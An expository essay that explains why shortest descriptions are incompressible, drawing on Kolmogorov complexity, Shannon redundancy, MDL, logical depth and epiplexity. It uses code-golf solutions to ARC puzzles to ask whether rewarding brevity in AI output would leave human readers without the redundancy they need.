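# Why the shortest descriptions are incompressible, and why human readers need redundancy

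## The argument in outline and the terms it needs

Algorithmic information theory measures the information in an object, such as a string of digits, by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. A basic result of the theory is that a shortest program has no pattern that could be used to shorten it further, so it looks like random data. People seem to read with the help of repetition, familiar patterns, names and signposts, which make a text longer and which a shortest program lacks. This becomes a problem when someone rewards writing for being short in the hope that readers will find it easy to understand.

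### One rule, two programs

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles on small coloured grids that researchers use to test AI systems. Each puzzle shows a few input grids with their outputs, and the solver has to find the rule. In puzzle 261 every cyan cell moves down one row and turns red. The computer receives the grids as tables of numbers, with 0 for black, 2 for red and 8 for cyan. A programmer who wanted other people to follow the rule might write it in Python like this:

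```
CYAN = 8
RED = 2

def move_down_and_recolour(grid):
    height, width = len(grid), len(grid[0])
    result = [[0] * width for _ in range(height)]
    for row in range(height - 1):
        for column in range(width):
            if grid[row][column] == CYAN:
                result[row + 1][column] = RED
    return result
```

That comes to about 320 bytes, a byte being eight bits or roughly one typed character. In 2025 Google ran a championship in code golf, the game of writing the shortest program for a given task, on 400 ARC puzzles. Yuchen Mao, whose team finished 19th, gives a 47-byte solution to the same puzzle in *Golfing ARC-AGI with a Evolutionary Agentic Loop* (2025):

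```
p=lambda g:[[v%3for v in r]for r in[g.pop()]+g]
```

`g.pop()` takes the bottom row off the grid, and the program puts it back on top, which pushes the other rows down by one. `v%3` replaces each number with its remainder after division by three, so 8 (cyan) becomes 2 (red) and 0 (black) stays 0.

The 47-byte program contains no names such as "cyan", "red" or "row". It doesn't state the rule either, because neither 8 nor 2 appears in it. A 152-byte version in the same collection still looks for 8 and writes 2, but a 57-byte version already divides by four instead. The short program works through an accident of arithmetic, and it would also turn a cell of colour 5 red. It needs the bottom row to be empty too, or coloured cells would reappear at the top. The puzzle never produces a grid where either fault shows, but a reader can't learn that from the program.

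The contest's organisers hoped for programs that people could use. Their abstract, *The 2025 Google Code Golf Championship* (2025), on the website of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, suggests that concise solutions stressing "robustness and simplicity" might become reference solutions for the puzzles. Players of code golf tend to expect code that is hard to read. In *Appendix A. Code golf* of his programming book *Seriously Good Software*, Marco Faella warns that the appendix contains the book's most obscure code and breaks every rule of style. Mao instructed the language model that did much of the team's golfing to optimise for size in bytes, "not efficiency or readability".

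### Bits, codes and redundancy

A bit is the information that settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities, such as the result of a coin toss. The word first appeared in print in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948), where Shannon credited it to the statistician J. W. Tukey. A teletype machine with 32 symbols sends five bits per symbol, because five yes-or-no answers pick out one symbol from 32.

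A code is a rule for turning strings of bits back into messages. Sender and receiver must agree on it in advance, a condition that Grünwald and Vitányi (2004) build into their definition in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*. Suppose messages use only the letters A, B, C and D, which the code writes as 0, 10, 110 and 111. Then 0111100 can only mean ADBA, because no code word is the beginning of another and the receiver can always tell where each letter ends. The description length of a message is the number of bits it takes in a stated code. ADBA takes seven bits in this code and eight in a code that uses two bits for every letter.

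Entropy is the average amount of information per symbol that comes from a source with known probabilities. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the formula is

H = p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + …

If A appears half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth of the time each, the sum is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3, or 1.75 bits per letter. The code above averages exactly 1.75 bits per letter on such messages, and by Shannon's coding theorem no code can have a lower average. The code achieves this by giving its shortest word to the most common letter, much as Morse code gives E a single dot.

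Shannon defined redundancy as one minus the ratio of a source's actual entropy to the highest entropy possible with the same symbols. The four letters in the example have an entropy of 1.75 bits each, and would have two bits each if they were equally likely. Their redundancy is therefore 1 − 1.75/2, or 12.5 per cent, which means the plain two-bit code wastes one bit in eight. In a natural language, much of the redundancy comes from the way symbols depend on their neighbours. An English reader hardly needs the u after a q, for example. Shannon estimated that ordinary English is roughly 50 per cent redundant. The redundant part of a message is the part that a receiver could predict or rebuild from the rest, given a stated code or stock of knowledge.

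None of these definitions involves understanding. Shannon set meaning aside at the start as irrelevant to the engineering problem of reproducing at one point a message selected at another.

### The shortest program, and which machine runs it

Entropy describes a source, and we can learn little from it about any single message the source sends. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that a source with only two possible messages has an entropy of at most one bit, however intricate those messages are. Kolmogorov thought this probabilistic measure was adequate for a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but could not see how to apply it to the information in a novel.

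The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops, on some fixed universal machine (one that can run any program, given a suitable interpreter). Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares two strings of 10,000 bits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line loop can print. The second comes from tossing a coin. The shortest program for it almost certainly has to contain the whole sequence, so the program is about as long as the string itself. Such a string is incompressible, meaning that no much shorter program can print it.

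Random strings therefore have the highest K, which is why the statistician Cosma Shalizi, in the notebook *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015), doubts that K is a useful measure of complexity, though it would be a good measure of randomness if anyone could calculate it. The notebook also explains why K, averaged over a source, equals the entropy up to a constant. If the decoding rule for the source's best code is written as a program, that program plus the code word for x will print x, so on average K can exceed the entropy by at most the fixed length of the decoder. K cannot on average fall below the entropy, because a set of shortest programs is itself a code.

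K seems to depend heavily on the choice of machine or programming language. The invariance theorem limits the damage. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c,

and the same holds with U and V exchanged. The proof, which *The Complexity of Things* spells out, needs a single construction: take the shortest program for x on V and put in front of it an interpreter for V, written for U. The constant c is the length of that interpreter, plus a little code to start it, and it stays the same whatever x is.

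If the interpreter takes 100,000 bits, its length is negligible for strings of a billion random bits, but the theorem is of little use for small objects. The 47-byte program is 376 bits long, while a language with a built-in command for "move cyan down and paint it red" would need only one symbol. Grünwald lists this dependence on syntax as one of two reasons statisticians cannot use K directly. The other is that no computer program can find the shortest program for every string.

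Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length (MDL) principle is the practical substitute. Under MDL, a statistician prefers the hypothesis H that minimizes L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the number needed to state the data D given H. For a scatter of n points on a graph, a straight line takes few bits to state but may leave large errors, which add bits to the second term. A curve that passes through every point leaves no errors but may need n coefficients. The smallest total usually comes from a curve between these extremes, with moderate complexity and moderate errors.

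The total still depends on the code chosen for hypotheses, since the same curve can take few bits to state in one code and many in another. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) states the same two-part sum for machine learning, where the same problem arises. To write down a neural network's parameters, someone must first round them, and the amount of rounding changes the relative size of the two terms.

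### The argument

The question comes up in AI safety because some researchers want to build systems that know little about people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant gave reasons for caution about designs that learn what people value, or that model or imitate human thinking in some other way. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *February 2019 Newsletter* (2019) quotes their call for "approaches that work well in the absence of human models". Their main idea is that a system that has learned little about people is less likely to manipulate them. One way to get such a system is to confine it to a narrow subject such as mathematics or engineering. People still have to read its results, but its designers cannot ask it to predict what those readers will understand, because that would require a model of people. They need something they can measure from the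 output alone, and length is the simplest candidate because it only requires counting symbols.

The case against using length runs as follows.

1. A shortest description is incompressible.
2. An incompressible text has no redundancy.
3. People need redundancy in order to read.
4. So if designers reward a system for the shortest output, it will give people what they cannot read.

A short mathematical proof shows that shortest descriptions are incompressible. Experiments on readers must determine whether people need redundancy, how much, and what kind. The argument links the two by going from a property of a string on a machine to a property of a text for its reader, so it holds only if the machine and the reader use the same code. The conclusion also assumes that rewarding brevity in training would bring a system's output close to the shortest possible.

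"Description" can mean the theory that someone has found or the text that a reader receives. Newton's law for a falling body is a brief theory. As Grünwald notes, a second-degree polynomial compresses a long table of heights and falling times. A textbook chapter that teaches the law runs to many pages without making the law any more complicated. Similarly, the rule in Puzzle 261 is the same whether it is written in 320 bytes or in 47. MDL favours a small L(H), which means a brief theory, but it doesn't specify how to explain that theory to a student. A designer who proposes to "reward short descriptions" might mean that the system should pick the theory with the fewest bits and then explain it at any length, or that the system should be penalized for every symbol on the page. The numbered argument is directed at the second proposal.

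The other word that needs defining is "shortest". *Elegant Lisp Programs*, by Chaitin, calls a program elegant if no smaller program has the same output, and few programs that people describe as short meet that definition. On the first puzzle of the golf championship, Mao's team cut its program from 98 bytes to 84 and then to 61, but could get no lower. The best public solution took 58 bytes and used a different construction. *ARC-GEN* (2025), which supplied the contest's puzzle generator, describes its own sample solutions only as very close to minimal. Even the 47-byte program for puzzle 261 spells out "for" and "in" twice.

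Researchers who take shortest programs as their ideal only approximate them in practice. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) solves ARC puzzles by looking for a short program that prints the whole collection with the answers filled in. A full search would involve a huge number of ever longer candidates, so the method fixes a template in advance and searches only for short values to fill its gaps.

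The same distinction applies to proofs. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) trained a language model to shorten proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and looked forward to AI proofs that would be "concise and readable" as well as correct. The model shortened proofs by an average of 87 per cent on MiniF2F, a set of competition problems, and by 57 per cent on PutnamBench, which draws on a harder university contest. Those percentages are relative to the original proofs and don't show how close the results are to the shortest possible ones.

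## Why a shortest program cannot be compressed, and when that matters

The proof that a shortest program is incompressible takes only a few lines. Let p be a shortest program for a string x, and suppose that a much shorter program, q, prints p. Then there is a roundabout way to produce x: run q to get p, and run p to get x. The machine needs an instruction to do this, which goes in front of q and amounts to "run the program that follows, then run whatever it prints". Call this instruction the wrapper, and let c be its length in bits. The wrapper and q together make a program for x with c + |q| bits, where |q| is the length of q. If q were more than c bits shorter than p, the combined program would be shorter than p, which is impossible because p is a shortest program for x. Every program that prints p therefore has at least |p| − c bits, or

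K(p) ≥ |p| − c.

The same wrapper works for every p and every x, so c depends only on the machine. *Elegant Lisp Programs* gives the size of a similar piece of code, a prefix that runs two programs in turn and returns both results. On a machine that Chaitin designed and programmed, this prefix takes 53 characters and a line break, or 432 bits.

The theorem is about p, and it holds however regular x is. For example, x could be a table of a billion digits full of obvious patterns. Those patterns make a short program possible, but p itself has no pattern that would shorten it by more than c bits.

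### Long programs and short ones

If c is 200 and a shortest program is 10,000 bits long, no program shorter than 9,800 bits can print it, so at most 2 per cent of it is redundant.

Like a shortest program, nearly any string cannot be compressed by much, including nearly any that a person could get by tossing a coin 10,000 times. There are 2^10,000 strings of 10,000 bits. There are at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^9,799 = 2^9,800 − 1 programs with fewer than 9,800 bits, and each prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2^200, or about 1.6 × 10^60, has a program that saves more than 200 bits. Fewer than one in 1,000 has a program that saves more than ten. *Kolmogorov Complexity*, a set of MIT lecture slides, gives the same counting argument for strings of any length.

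With a wrapper of 200 bits, the inequality for a 150-bit program becomes K(p) ≥ −50, which is true of every string and so uninformative. Even if the 47-byte program for puzzle 261 were a shortest program, the same wrapper would guarantee only that 176 of its 376 bits were irreducible, and a wrapper of 432 bits would guarantee nothing. A short formula can be both minimal and readable. For example, `a^2+b^2=c^2` takes 88 bits at eight bits per character and contains `^2` three times, but it may still be the shortest way to write Pythagoras's theorem in that notation, because any device for avoiding the repetition would add more bits than it saved.

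The claim that an incompressible text has no redundancy is therefore true only to within c bits. If c is 200, that is 25 typed characters, which is negligible in a long program but may be all of a short one.

### What "looks random" means

Long strings of coin tosses have many statistical properties. For example, about half the digits are ones, and the block 0110 appears about n/16 times in n digits. Mathematicians could prove one at a time that incompressible strings have these properties. In *The Definition of Random Sequences*, Martin-Löf (1966) proved it for all of them at once by first defining a statistical test.

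A test is a rule for rejecting strings as too regular, at levels m = 1, 2, 3 and so on. At level m it may reject at most one in 2^m of the strings of any given length. If it rejects a string at one level, it must also reject it at every lower level. The test must be computable in the sense that some program can list the strings it rejects. One such test counts ones. For strings of 10,000 bits, its level 10 rejects those with fewer than about 4,835 ones or more than about 5,165. Coin tossing gives counts that extreme about once in a thousand tries.

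Suppose that a string of n bits fails some test at level m. A program can list the n-bit strings that the test rejects at that level, and there are at most 2^(n−m) of them, so a number with n − m bits can identify the string in the list. Together, that number and the listing program describe the string and save m bits, minus the length of the listing program and a few bits of bookkeeping. If the string can't be compressed by more than 200 bits, it can fail the test only up to a level of about 200 plus the length of the listing program. This is what it means for a shortest program to pass every computable test for regularity, up to a constant.

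Martin-Löf also proved the converse by combining all the tests into one universal test. The highest level at which a string fails this test equals, up to a constant, the number of bits that the shortest program for the string saves.

Because of the constant, a shortest program can still contain small patterns. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) gives the example of a test that rejects a string at level m if it begins with m zeros. With c at 200, a shortest program of 10,000 bits might begin with 200 zeros, but could not begin with 2,000 unless the constants were much larger. It might also have only about 4,200 ones.

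*Randomness*, a survey of attempts to define random sequences, explains why the definition has to mention computability. For every infinite sequence there is a test that rejects only that sequence, so no sequence could pass every test. But no program can carry out most of these tests, and almost all sequences pass all the tests that programs can carry out. The survey adds that a sequence might still have regularities that no program could detect. For a finite string, anyone can write a program that contains the string and rejects it, but the constant for that test is about as large as the string's length. A person who already knows p can therefore recognise it at once without contradicting the theorem.

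A string that looks random can also be full of meaning. In *Irreducible Complexity in Pure Mathematics*, Chaitin describes Ω, the probability that a program eventually stops if its bits are chosen by coin tosses. Each program of N bits that stops adds 1/2^N to Ω. On a toy machine where only the programs 0001, 000001 and 000011 stop, Ω is 1/16 + 1/64 + 1/64, which is 0.00011 in binary.

On a universal machine, the first N bits of Ω determine which programs of up to N bits ever stop. To find out which, you run all programs side by side and add up the contributions of those that have stopped, until the sum agrees with the first N bits of Ω. Any program of up to N bits that is still running then will run forever, because its contribution would push the sum above Ω. This would take an enormous amount of time. Many open questions in mathematics come down to whether some program stops, so these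 bits would be useful, but they are incompressible. On Chaitin's own machine, a program that prints the first N bits of Ω must have more than N − 8,000 bits.

The choice of machine determines every digit of Ω and the alphabetically first shortest program for any x, so neither is a product of chance. A page of symbols that looks like noise may therefore still have content.

### Keywords, decoders and packed strings

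The bits of a Python program aren't random, because the program contains words such as "for" and "return" and mostly uses the 95 printable characters of a standard keyboard, each stored in eight bits. Choosing one of 95 characters takes only about 6.6 bits, so recoding the characters alone would save 18 per cent. Chaitin found the same waste in LISP, the programming language of *Elegant Lisp Programs*, because LISP's syntax makes some of the bits predictable. Programs on his machine therefore consist of a LISP expression followed by raw binary data, in which every bit can carry information.

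The theorem still holds for Python if we count in Python's own characters. The wrapper is then `exec()`, a six-character command that runs text as a program. If a Python expression evaluates to the text of p, putting `exec()` around that expression gives a program that does the same work as p. So if p is a shortest Python program, no expression more than six characters shorter than p can evaluate to its text. The text may still have redundancy, but Python has no shorter way of writing it, counting the wrapper.

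That overhead becomes negligible in long programs. Suppose a 300-character decoder can take a densely packed string, turn it back into ordinary Python and run it. If redundancy accounts for w of the L characters in a shortest program, the packed string needs only L − w characters, and the decoder and string together take L − w + 300. This total cannot be less than L, because the original was a shortest program, so w is at most 300. In a program of 30,000 characters, that is 1 per cent. Keywords and repeated names can fill a shortest program of 300 characters, but nearly all of a 30,000-character one must be as dense as a packed string. The natural form for such a program is a small decoder followed by a large payload. A large output needs a program this long only if the output is complex.

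Code golfers do write programs of this form. Shibata (2025), in *NeurIPS 2025*, describes how one team in the Google championship shortened its longer solutions by putting compressed binary data into the program and unpacking it at run time. Of the standard compressors that Python supplies, zlib worked best for most programs. One way to write the wrapper takes 60 bytes, with the payload in place of the dots:

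```
#coding:L1
import zlib
exec(zlib.decompress(bytes('...','L1')))
```

The decompressor is much larger than this, but it comes with Python, so only the code that calls it counts toward the program's length. Still, 60 bytes is too much for a small puzzle. The best public solution to the championship's first puzzle is 58 bytes, which is shorter than the wrapper alone.

Packing also changes what a golfer should write. zlib's format stores text either as single characters or as copies of earlier passages, and a copy takes little space. A longer source that repeats itself may therefore pack into fewer bytes than a shorter one that doesn't. Shibata's slides list "Code Golf" and "Compressed Code Golf" as separate skills. The repetition is in the unpacked text, though, so someone who opens the submitted file sees only the compressed payload.

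The same thing happens in JavaScript. 3perf's *Performance Archaeology* describes a file that opened with `eval(function(p,a,c,k,e,r){` and contained a long string of fragments such as `7 12(){n.1b(b)`. The developer who found it thought the code was weird and had to do some research to learn that it came from Packer, a 2004 tool that replaces words with short codes. In this file, `7` stands for "function". The payload still has brackets and full stops in the usual places, so it could be compressed further, but it was already hard to recognise as a program.

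Better compression usually needs a larger decoder, which is only worth including in a larger program. Siorki's *RegPack*, which replaces repeated passages in JavaScript, is meant for programs of one to four kilobytes. *Roadroller*, which needs much more memory and running time, is usable from about four kilobytes up.

In other cases, the size limit leaves no room for a decoder. A puzzle described on CTFtime, a website for hacking competitions, asked for a program of at most 51 bytes that would print 127 bytes of Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". The solver ruled out embedding or compressing the text, searched the computer for a copy, and found one in a cryptography library, where programmers had used it as test data for a cipher. The shortest program could be this short because it only had to fetch text the machine already had.

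### Why nobody can certify the minimum

Chaitin (1974), in *Information-Theoretic Computational Complexity*, recalls a programming course at Columbia University in the early 1960s, where students competed to write the shortest program for each exercise. A student might write a 28-instruction program that printed the prime numbers, then search for a long time without finding a shorter one. That would not prove that 28 was the minimum, and the students could not see how to begin a proof.

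*Elegant Lisp Programs* shows that there is a general limit on proving that a program is the shortest one that produces its output. Take a formal theory, meaning axioms and rules precise enough for a computer to list all the theorems one by one, and suppose that the listing program takes N characters of LISP. Chaitin adds 410 characters to make a program that searches the theorems for one stating that some program longer than N + 410 characters is a shortest program. If the search finds one, the combined program runs the program named in the theorem and returns the result. It would then produce the same output with only N + 410 characters, so the theorem would be false. If the theory proves only true statements, it therefore contains no such theorem, and the search never ends.

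A theory of N characters therefore cannot prove that any program longer than N + 410 characters is shortest. If the axioms and rules take 5,000 characters, the limit is 5,410. There are infinitely many shortest programs, but a theory can prove only finitely many of them to be shortest. Mathematicians can raise the limit by adding axioms, but this makes the theory longer.

A similar argument shows that no program can calculate K for every string. Suppose one could, and it took 5,000 bits. We could add a loop that goes through all strings in order and prints the first whose K is above 1,000,000. The loop might take another thousand bits, and the number takes 20. The resulting program of about 6,000 bits would print a string that no program of up to a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. MIT's slides use this reasoning to show that no algorithm can even decide, for every string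 and every number, whether the string's K is at most that number.

A computer can still approach K(x) from above. It can run all the shorter programs side by side and record the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. That length eventually falls to K(x), but in general nobody can tell when it has, because some even shorter programs are still running and any of them might print x later.

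The same limit applies to confirming that a text is incompressible. For every sound formal theory there is some length, perhaps 10,000 bits, such that the theory cannot prove, for any particular string, that it needs a program longer than that. The counting argument shows that nearly all strings of 20,000 bits do need one. A designer who rewards brevity can measure the length of a system's output and compare it with the shortest anyone else has found, but has no general way to measure how far it is from the minimum.

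### Programs that are only very short

The proof carries over to programs that are close to the minimum. Let p be d bits longer than the shortest program for x. The wrapper and q together still need at least K(x) bits, which is now |p| − d, and so

K(p) ≥ |p| − c − d.

If c is 200, d is 500 and p is 10,000 bits long, no program under 9,300 bits can print p. Each unnecessary bit in p lowers this minimum by one bit. If p is twice as long as it needs to be, up to half of it, plus the 200 bits from c, may be redundant.

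Five hundred bits hold about 62 characters, or one line of comment. If a shortest program has 100,000 bits, a version 10 per cent longer has room for 1,250 more characters, or about 200 words of explanation. But the extra bits need not be helpful. They could be the results of 10,000 coin tosses that the program never uses, and the longer version would still be incompressible.

In real systems d is unknown, and it can be large even after much effort. Entrants in js13kGames, a contest for browser games that fit into 13 kilobytes, had spent years refining their compression tools. When Roadroller appeared in 2021, it took at least one or two kilobytes off files that the best of those tools had already packed, according to Mazur (2021), in *W3C Games CG November 2021*, and at least 35 entries used it. So a better compressor could still remove roughly a tenth of data that had looked fully compressed.

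A rough approximation of the shortest program can still be useful. ARC Prize, which runs a contest on the ARC puzzles, describes the system from *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* as "neural code golf" and credits it with solving 20 to 34 per cent of the original puzzle set and about 4 per cent of its harder successor. The system's fixed template may keep it far from the shortest program, and the system cannot determine whether it does.

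A weaker version of the theorem holds for every such system. Suppose a search keeps every shortening it finds and also tries packing its own output. When it stops, the program has no regularity left that the search could detect and use to save more space than a decoder would take up. Patterns the search cannot detect may remain, as they did in the packed games, and so may patterns too small to justify a decoder.

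Comments, spacing and descriptive names are among the easiest things to remove from a program. Ordinary tools delete comments and change `height` to `h` by fixed rules, without any search, before compression begins. RegPack, for instance, is designed for code that has already been through such a tool, and it renames the variables again to save more characters. A length reward can therefore remove everything a programmer wrote for other people while the program is still far from its minimum length, when the theorem guarantees very little about it.

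## How redundancy depends on the reader's knowledge and computing time

The second premise is that an incompressible text has no redundancy. The proof concerns a blank machine with unlimited time and no knowledge beyond a programming language. A person reading the same text knows something about its subject and may have only an hour. Both differences affect how much of the text that person could predict.

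### What the reader already knows

Conditional complexity, written K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when the machine already has y. For a human reader, y stands for what they already know, such as the contents of a handbook.

Suppose a handbook lists 1,024 materials with a nine-digit measurement for each, and the digits follow no rule. A report gives the measurements of 100 of them in random order, without the materials' names. Nine digits take about 30 bits, so the report takes about 3,000, and a machine without the handbook needs a program of about that length to print it. A machine with the handbook needs only the position of each entry, which takes ten bits because 2^10 is 1,024. K(x|y), where x is the report and y is the handbook, is therefore about 1,000 bits, and two thirds of the report is redundant for anyone who knows the handbook. If a smudge hides the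 last four digits of a measurement, a reader who knows the handbook can nearly always restore them, because the chance that another entry starts with the same five digits is only about 1 per cent.

Extra knowledge never makes the shortest program much longer, since a program need not use y:

K(x|y) ≤ K(x) + c.

The proof that shortest programs are incompressible also works when the machine has y. If p is a shortest program for x on such a machine, then K(p|y) ≥ |p| − c. So a text that is as short as possible for readers who have the handbook has no redundancy for them, apart from a constant. In the example, that text is a list of 100 positions, and someone without the handbook could not recover any of the measurements from it.

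The premise therefore holds when the writer shortens the text for a machine that is given exactly the reader's knowledge. Some redundancy remains if the reader knows more than that. If the machine has information the reader lacks, the text may leave out things the reader can't supply.

A shortest program can also be redundant to a reader who already knows its output. Suppose p is a shortest program for x and is 10,000 bits long. Given x and the number 10,000, a machine can run all programs of that length side by side until one prints x. This finds a shortest program for x, perhaps p itself, using only a few bits of information beyond x. But there are 2^10,000 programs to try, so no real reader could do this.

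### Buried redundancy

This Python program prints all the prime numbers below a million:

```
for n in range(2,10**6):
 if all(n%d for d in range(2,n)):print(n)
```

The program has 66 characters, and its output has 538,468, counting a line break after each of the 78,498 primes. A reader with the printed output can look up whether 999,983 is prime, but one with only the program has to run it. That takes about 37.6 billion divisions, because the program tries every smaller number as a divisor of each prime.

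*Algorithmic statistics* (Vereshchagin and Shen, 2016) quotes a passage in which the physicist Charles Bennett contrasts a message's obvious redundancy, such as verbatim repetition, with its "buried redundancy", the "parts predictable only with difficulty". His example of buried redundancy is an ephemeris, a table that gives the positions of the moon and planets for every day of a century. The table has no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions, but it saves its owner the labour of recalculating the daily positions. Bennett proposed measuring a message's value by the work it saves the receiver.

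A shortest program removes buried redundancy because K measures a program's length, not its running time. Suppose a text consists of two parts, a and b, and an instruction of r bits is enough to compute b from a. Replacing b with the instruction shortens the text whenever b is longer than r bits plus a small overhead, however long the computation takes. A minimal text therefore can't contain a long table, worked example or intermediate result that some shorter instruction would reproduce.

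Logical depth is Bennett's measure of how much computation went into an object. The obvious definition is the running time of the object's shortest program, but this depends too much on the choice of machine, because a tiny difference in length can decide which of two programs is the shortest. The prime table shows how much can turn on a few characters. No composite number needs a divisor above its square root to expose it, so the program can stop looking there:

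```
for n in range(2,10**6):
 if all(n%d for d in range(2,int(n**.5)+1)):print(n)
```

This takes 11 more characters and cuts the work to about 70 million divisions, less than a five-hundredth of what it was.

Bennett's eventual definition therefore includes a margin, s. The depth of x at significance s is the shortest time in which a program compressible by fewer than s bits can output x. This rules out a program that contains the prime table and prints it. Such a program is fast, but it is compressible by more than four million bits, because 66 characters can generate the table. The blog post *what increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012) justifies the exclusion on the grounds that a program compressible by s bits is a poor explanation of its output, because it makes "s bits worth of ad-hoc assumptions".

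Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, applies the measure to some simple cases. Coin tosses are shallow because the program that contains and prints them is fast and can't be compressed. A long row of zeros is also shallow, because a short loop prints it quickly. The second million digits of pi look random but may be deep, because a small program can compute them, but only slowly. Bennett points out that this is unproven, since a small, fast program might exist.

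A shortest program is an incompressible string, so it is shallow. Even when its output is deep, the program contains none of the output's buried redundancy, and a reader can recover that redundancy only by doing the computation.

### Charging for running time

One remedy might be to charge for time as well as length. Leonid Levin's measure Kt, which the logician Jan Krajíček has adapted to proofs, adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

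Kt(x) = the smallest value of |p| + log₂ t, over all programs p that print x in t steps.

The logarithm has a technical advantage. Vereshchagin and Shen explain that one machine can simulate another with its running time multiplied by a fixed factor, which adds only a constant to log₂ t, much as the interpreter adds a constant to the length of the program. Kt also determines roughly how long a search for the program would take. A machine that runs all programs side by side, halving a program's share of the time for every extra bit of length, needs about 2^Kt steps to print x.

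Counting eight bits per character and one step per division (or per character printed, for the table), the three ways of supplying the primes compare as follows:

| Text | Length in bits | Steps | Length + log₂ of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed table | 4,307,744 | about 540,000 | about 4,307,763 |
| Program that stops at the square root | 616 | about 70 million | about 642 |
| Program that tries every divisor | 528 | about 37.6 billion | about 563 |

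The slowest program still has the lowest Kt, because the faster program's 88 extra bits reduce the time term by only nine bits. To keep Kt from rising, each extra bit must at least halve the running time, so a ten-character hint, which takes 80 bits, would have to make the computation about 10^24 times faster. A reward that penalized time at this rate would still favor removing almost everything that a writer adds to save readers work.

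With a fixed time limit of 100 million divisions, the slowest program is no longer allowed, and the 11 extra characters can stay. They express a fact about divisors that the reader could have worked out, so they are useful buried redundancy.

The proof of incompressibility also weakens under a time limit. It relies on producing x by decompressing a compressed copy of the shortest program and then running it, and both steps must now finish within the limit. If decompression takes too long, the shortest program that meets the limit can itself be highly compressible. How much redundancy a minimal description can contain therefore depends on the time limit.

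### Short descriptions that look random

Both Kt and a time limit are based on the number of steps needed to run a program that someone already has. A reader who has only the output has to find the pattern in it, which is harder.

Cryptographers rely on this difference. A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string. By definition, no fast algorithm can tell the output from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. Equivalently, no fast algorithm without the seed can predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing. "Fast" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes one common design, which encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key.

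Suppose the generator takes 10,000 bits to write down, the seed has 256 bits and the output has a million. A program of little more than 10,000 bits prints the output, so the output's K is about 1 per cent of its length. Its Kt is only slightly higher, because the program runs quickly. A reader with unlimited time could try all 2^256 seeds and find that 99 per cent of the output was redundant. The whole output looks like noise to any fast reader without the seed, but a reader who has the seed and the generator's code can predict every bit.

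The report on materials was incompressible for a blank machine but largely predictable to an informed reader. The pseudorandom string, by contrast, is highly compressible but has no redundancy that a fast reader can use. A text can therefore be much longer than its shortest description without being any easier to read. This assumes that pseudorandom generators exist, which nobody has proved. They exist only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography also depends on these functions.

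### What a bounded observer can learn

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that fits this kind of reader better, called epiplexity (short for epistemic complexity). It is meant to capture how much structure an observer with limited computing time can extract from data.

The definition starts from the two-part sum of minimum description length. Let X be a random source of data, for instance one that produces whole datasets. Among all programs P that can calculate the probability of a dataset, and produce samples, within a time limit T, choose the one that minimizes

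|P| + the average of log₂(1/P(X)).

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the average number of bits needed to record the data using the program. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity, S_T(X), and the second is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X). Roughly, S_T measures the patterns the observer has learned, and H_T measures what still looks random.

Coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program assigns every string the same probability and no other program does better. A repeating pattern such as 010101 has little of either. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a pseudorandom generator is almost the same as coin tosses on both measures. For n bits of output, the time-bounded entropy is at least about n − 2 bits, apart from a correction that depends on how well fast algorithms can distinguish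 the output from coin tosses. The output's ordinary entropy is only the length of the seed.

Nobody can search all the programs in the definition, so the experiments used neural networks to make two estimates. The simpler one measures the area between a network's training curve, which shows how many bits per symbol the network still needs as it learns, and the curve's final level. The area is small if the network never improves or if it learns everything at once, and large if it improves steadily over a long period. The other estimate counts the bits needed to pass a trained network's knowledge to a second network. It is more rigorous but usually two to ten times slower to compute.

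One experiment trained neural networks to predict cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change in steps. Each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, which makes eight possible cases, so eight bits specify a rule. The networks saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 steps. Under rule 15 they soon predicted it perfectly, which left little epiplexity or entropy. Under rule 30 they failed to predict it, which gave maximal entropy and no epiplexity. Under rule 54 they kept improving throughout training, and the estimated epiplexity was high. All three rules take eight bits to state, but a learner with limited time can extract very different amounts of structure from their results.

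An observer with enough computing power can apply rule 54 repeatedly, which takes very little description. An observer with less has to learn about larger patterns, such as shapes called gliders that travel along the row, and what happens when they collide. Finzi and colleagues compared a network that predicted the final row directly with one that could work through the intermediate rows. With little computing power, the direct network did better, and its epiplexity rose, presumably as it learned more of these patterns. Above a certain amount of computing power, the step-by-step network overtook it, and the best description abruptly became shorter.

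Everything about gliders follows from the eight-bit rule, so a shortest program would not include a separate description of them. An observer with limited time predicts better with that description. This is direct evidence that the best description for such an observer can be longer than the shortest one. But the experiment used neural networks as observers, so it doesn't show how much redundancy of this kind a human reader needs.

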